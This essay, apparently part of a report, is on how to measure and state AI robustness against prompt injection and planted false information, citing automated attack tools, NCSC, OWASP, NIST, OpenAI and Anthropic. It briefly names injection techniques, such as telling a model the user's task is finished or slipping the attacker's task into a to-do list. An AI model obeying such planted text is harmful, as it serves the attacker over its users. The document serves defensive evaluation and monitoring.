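PISmith had collected more working attacks against both models (7,132 compared with 4,282 for Qwen3-4B, and 1,783 compared with 1,671 for Llama), but its attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows.

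"Three of four" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so three of the rows differ by only one or two tasks. Only the first row shows a large gap, 19 tasks against 11. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots and are a poor guide to average use.

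The contents of the attacks are better evidence. He and colleagues had a language model break each successful attack into techniques, such as saying that the user's task is already finished or listing the attacker's task on a to-do list. They built a dictionary of the recurring techniques and had a model grade, from 0 to 1, how well it explained unseen attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stalled or declined after the first two rounds. Both tools include checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had already found that the tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters.

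The tool from He and colleagues earns a reward for techniques missing from the dictionary, and it reached about 0.6. They designed both the tool and the measure, so the comparison favours them, but the resulting agents also did well in the attack tests. On the 40 weak spots, attackers with roughly 250 tries per task succeeded 0% to 10% of the time across three models. Zero successes in 40 would still allow a true success rate of up to about 7%. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 62%.

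A developer could report the number of techniques instead of the number of attacks, but researchers have not agreed on how to count techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that earlier work on automatic attacks offers no standard way of classifying injection techniques. Similarly, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that papers on defences use different assumptions and methods, so their results are routinely impossible to compare.

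A useful measure of how widely a model has been tested against false information would count the separate claims, subjects and apparent sources in the tests. Rewording one false dose for one drug ten thousand times tests very little beyond that dose.

### What official bodies and laboratories say

The strongest official warnings concern injected instructions. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated". SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation. The inseparability theorem starts from the same point. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He adds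 that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims full resistance. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% against Claude Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards, and wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk. Both companies had an interest in presenting their products as safe, which makes these admissions more credible.

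In August 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, updated its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project leads: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

That advice suits injected instructions better than false facts, because restricting an agent's actions does little for a patient who reads the wrong dose.

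OWASP treats misinformation as a separate risk and moved it from ninth place to seventh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the recommended remedies include basing answers on authoritative, current sources and checking claims before acting on them. Three-quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and the rest from 6,639 recorded incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security company Mend.io, reports that voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data. But OWASP's category includes hallucinations and biased data, so the incident data don't show how often someone inserted the false information.

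NIST's taxonomy comes closest to the subject of false information, because it covers poisoned training data and poisoned document collections as well as prompt injection. NIST warns that poisoned data may be very difficult to detect in a large training set, and that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". It describes the results on certified defences as encouraging but calls for more research on applying them to very large models. Because the taxonomy classifies attacks, it leaves out false statements published by people who believe them.

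The warnings about prompt injection don't prove whether a model can resist false facts, since a model could obey every command it reads and still identify capital cities correctly.

### After a failure

A claim about resistance should state what the developer will do about the failures that the measured rate predicts.

Monitoring has to come first, because nobody can correct an error they haven't noticed. Random checks are slow to find rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers a day about one drug, and one in 1,000 is false. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the answers would take nearly three years, on average, to find a false one. They would do better to follow up complaints, watch for retractions, and ask the chatbot the same test questions every day to see whether any answer changes.

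David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. He says an attacker usually needs several attempts, so failed tool calls can give early warning. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports similar advice from OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel, who wants monitoring that runs as fast as the agents being monitored. A false page gives less warning, because reading a page and repeating it is normal behavior for a model. For falsified training data, OWASP's *LLM03*, an entry from an earlier edition of the list, suggests an alert when the number of skewed answers passes a threshold, along with human review.

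*Attribution* means finding out where a falsehood came from. If the log includes the retrieved pages and any stored notes, the developer can remove them one at a time and ask the question again. If the model still gives the false answer with an empty context, the falsehood probably came from training, and the developer has to search the training records for documents containing it. Showing sources to users also helps, since a user who sees that a dose comes from an unfamiliar website may report it.

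*Correction* can then be quick if the false information is outside the weights. The developer excludes the page from search, deletes the note, or adds the right information to the prompt. A filter can block one known false answer, in several wordings, until a better fix is ready. These fixes don't help people who have already read the false answer, so the developer should use the logs to find those people and tell them it was wrong.

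Retraining, the remedy for a falsehood in the weights, is slow and uncertain. The developer has to test the retrained model on tasks that use the corrected fact as well as on direct questions, because the card game about capitals revealed damage that direct questions had missed. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something are also unreliable. NIST notes that attackers have extracted supposedly unlearned material from models.

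OpenAI runs a continuous loop for its browser agent in which an automatic attacker searches for new injections and the company trains the agent against those that succeed. The same loop could work for planted falsehoods, as long as testers keep some cases out of training. Once a model has trained on a case, passing it is no longer evidence about how the model will handle new ones. Old test results also don't automatically apply to a retrained model.

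### Two claims

A developer might be tempted to write:

> Our assistant is immune to misinformation.

The claim that a language model is fully resistant to inserted false information is indefensible. It covers every route of insertion and every adversary, including one who controls all the text on a subject, and no model can meet that standard and still answer questions. It also gives a buyer nothing to check, and one false answer refutes it.

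A pharmacy with an assistant that searches the web could defend something like this, with invented figures:

> In November 2026 we tested version 4.1 of our assistant against false statements from users and false pages in its search results. All questions were about medicines in our drug reference. The testers knew our defences. They could send up to 20 messages, or control up to two of the ten pages the assistant read, and could revise each attempt 50 times. The assistant presented the falsehood as true in 4 of 1,500 cases with false user statements (0.3%, upper bound 0.6%) and 15 of 1,500 cases with false pages (1%, upper bound 1.5%). It wrongly rejected 6% of true corrections. We did not test for false information in its training data. The assistant cites its sources in its answers. We log all answers, review reported errors within one working day, exclude false pages, and tell customers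 who received a false answer. If an error comes from training, we block the answer until a retrained version passes these tests. We repeat the tests after every update.

The rates are easy to misread because they cover only questions affected by an attack. If the assistant answers a million questions a year and 2,000 of them retrieve one or two false pages as convincing as the testers' own, the pharmacy should expect about 20, perhaps 30, false answers from those 2,000. The figures would not apply if a forger controlled three of the ten pages, or if the medicine were missing from the reference.

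If the assistant read each page separately and took a vote, the pharmacy could add a certificate for some answers, but it would still need the drug reference to check whether those answers were right.
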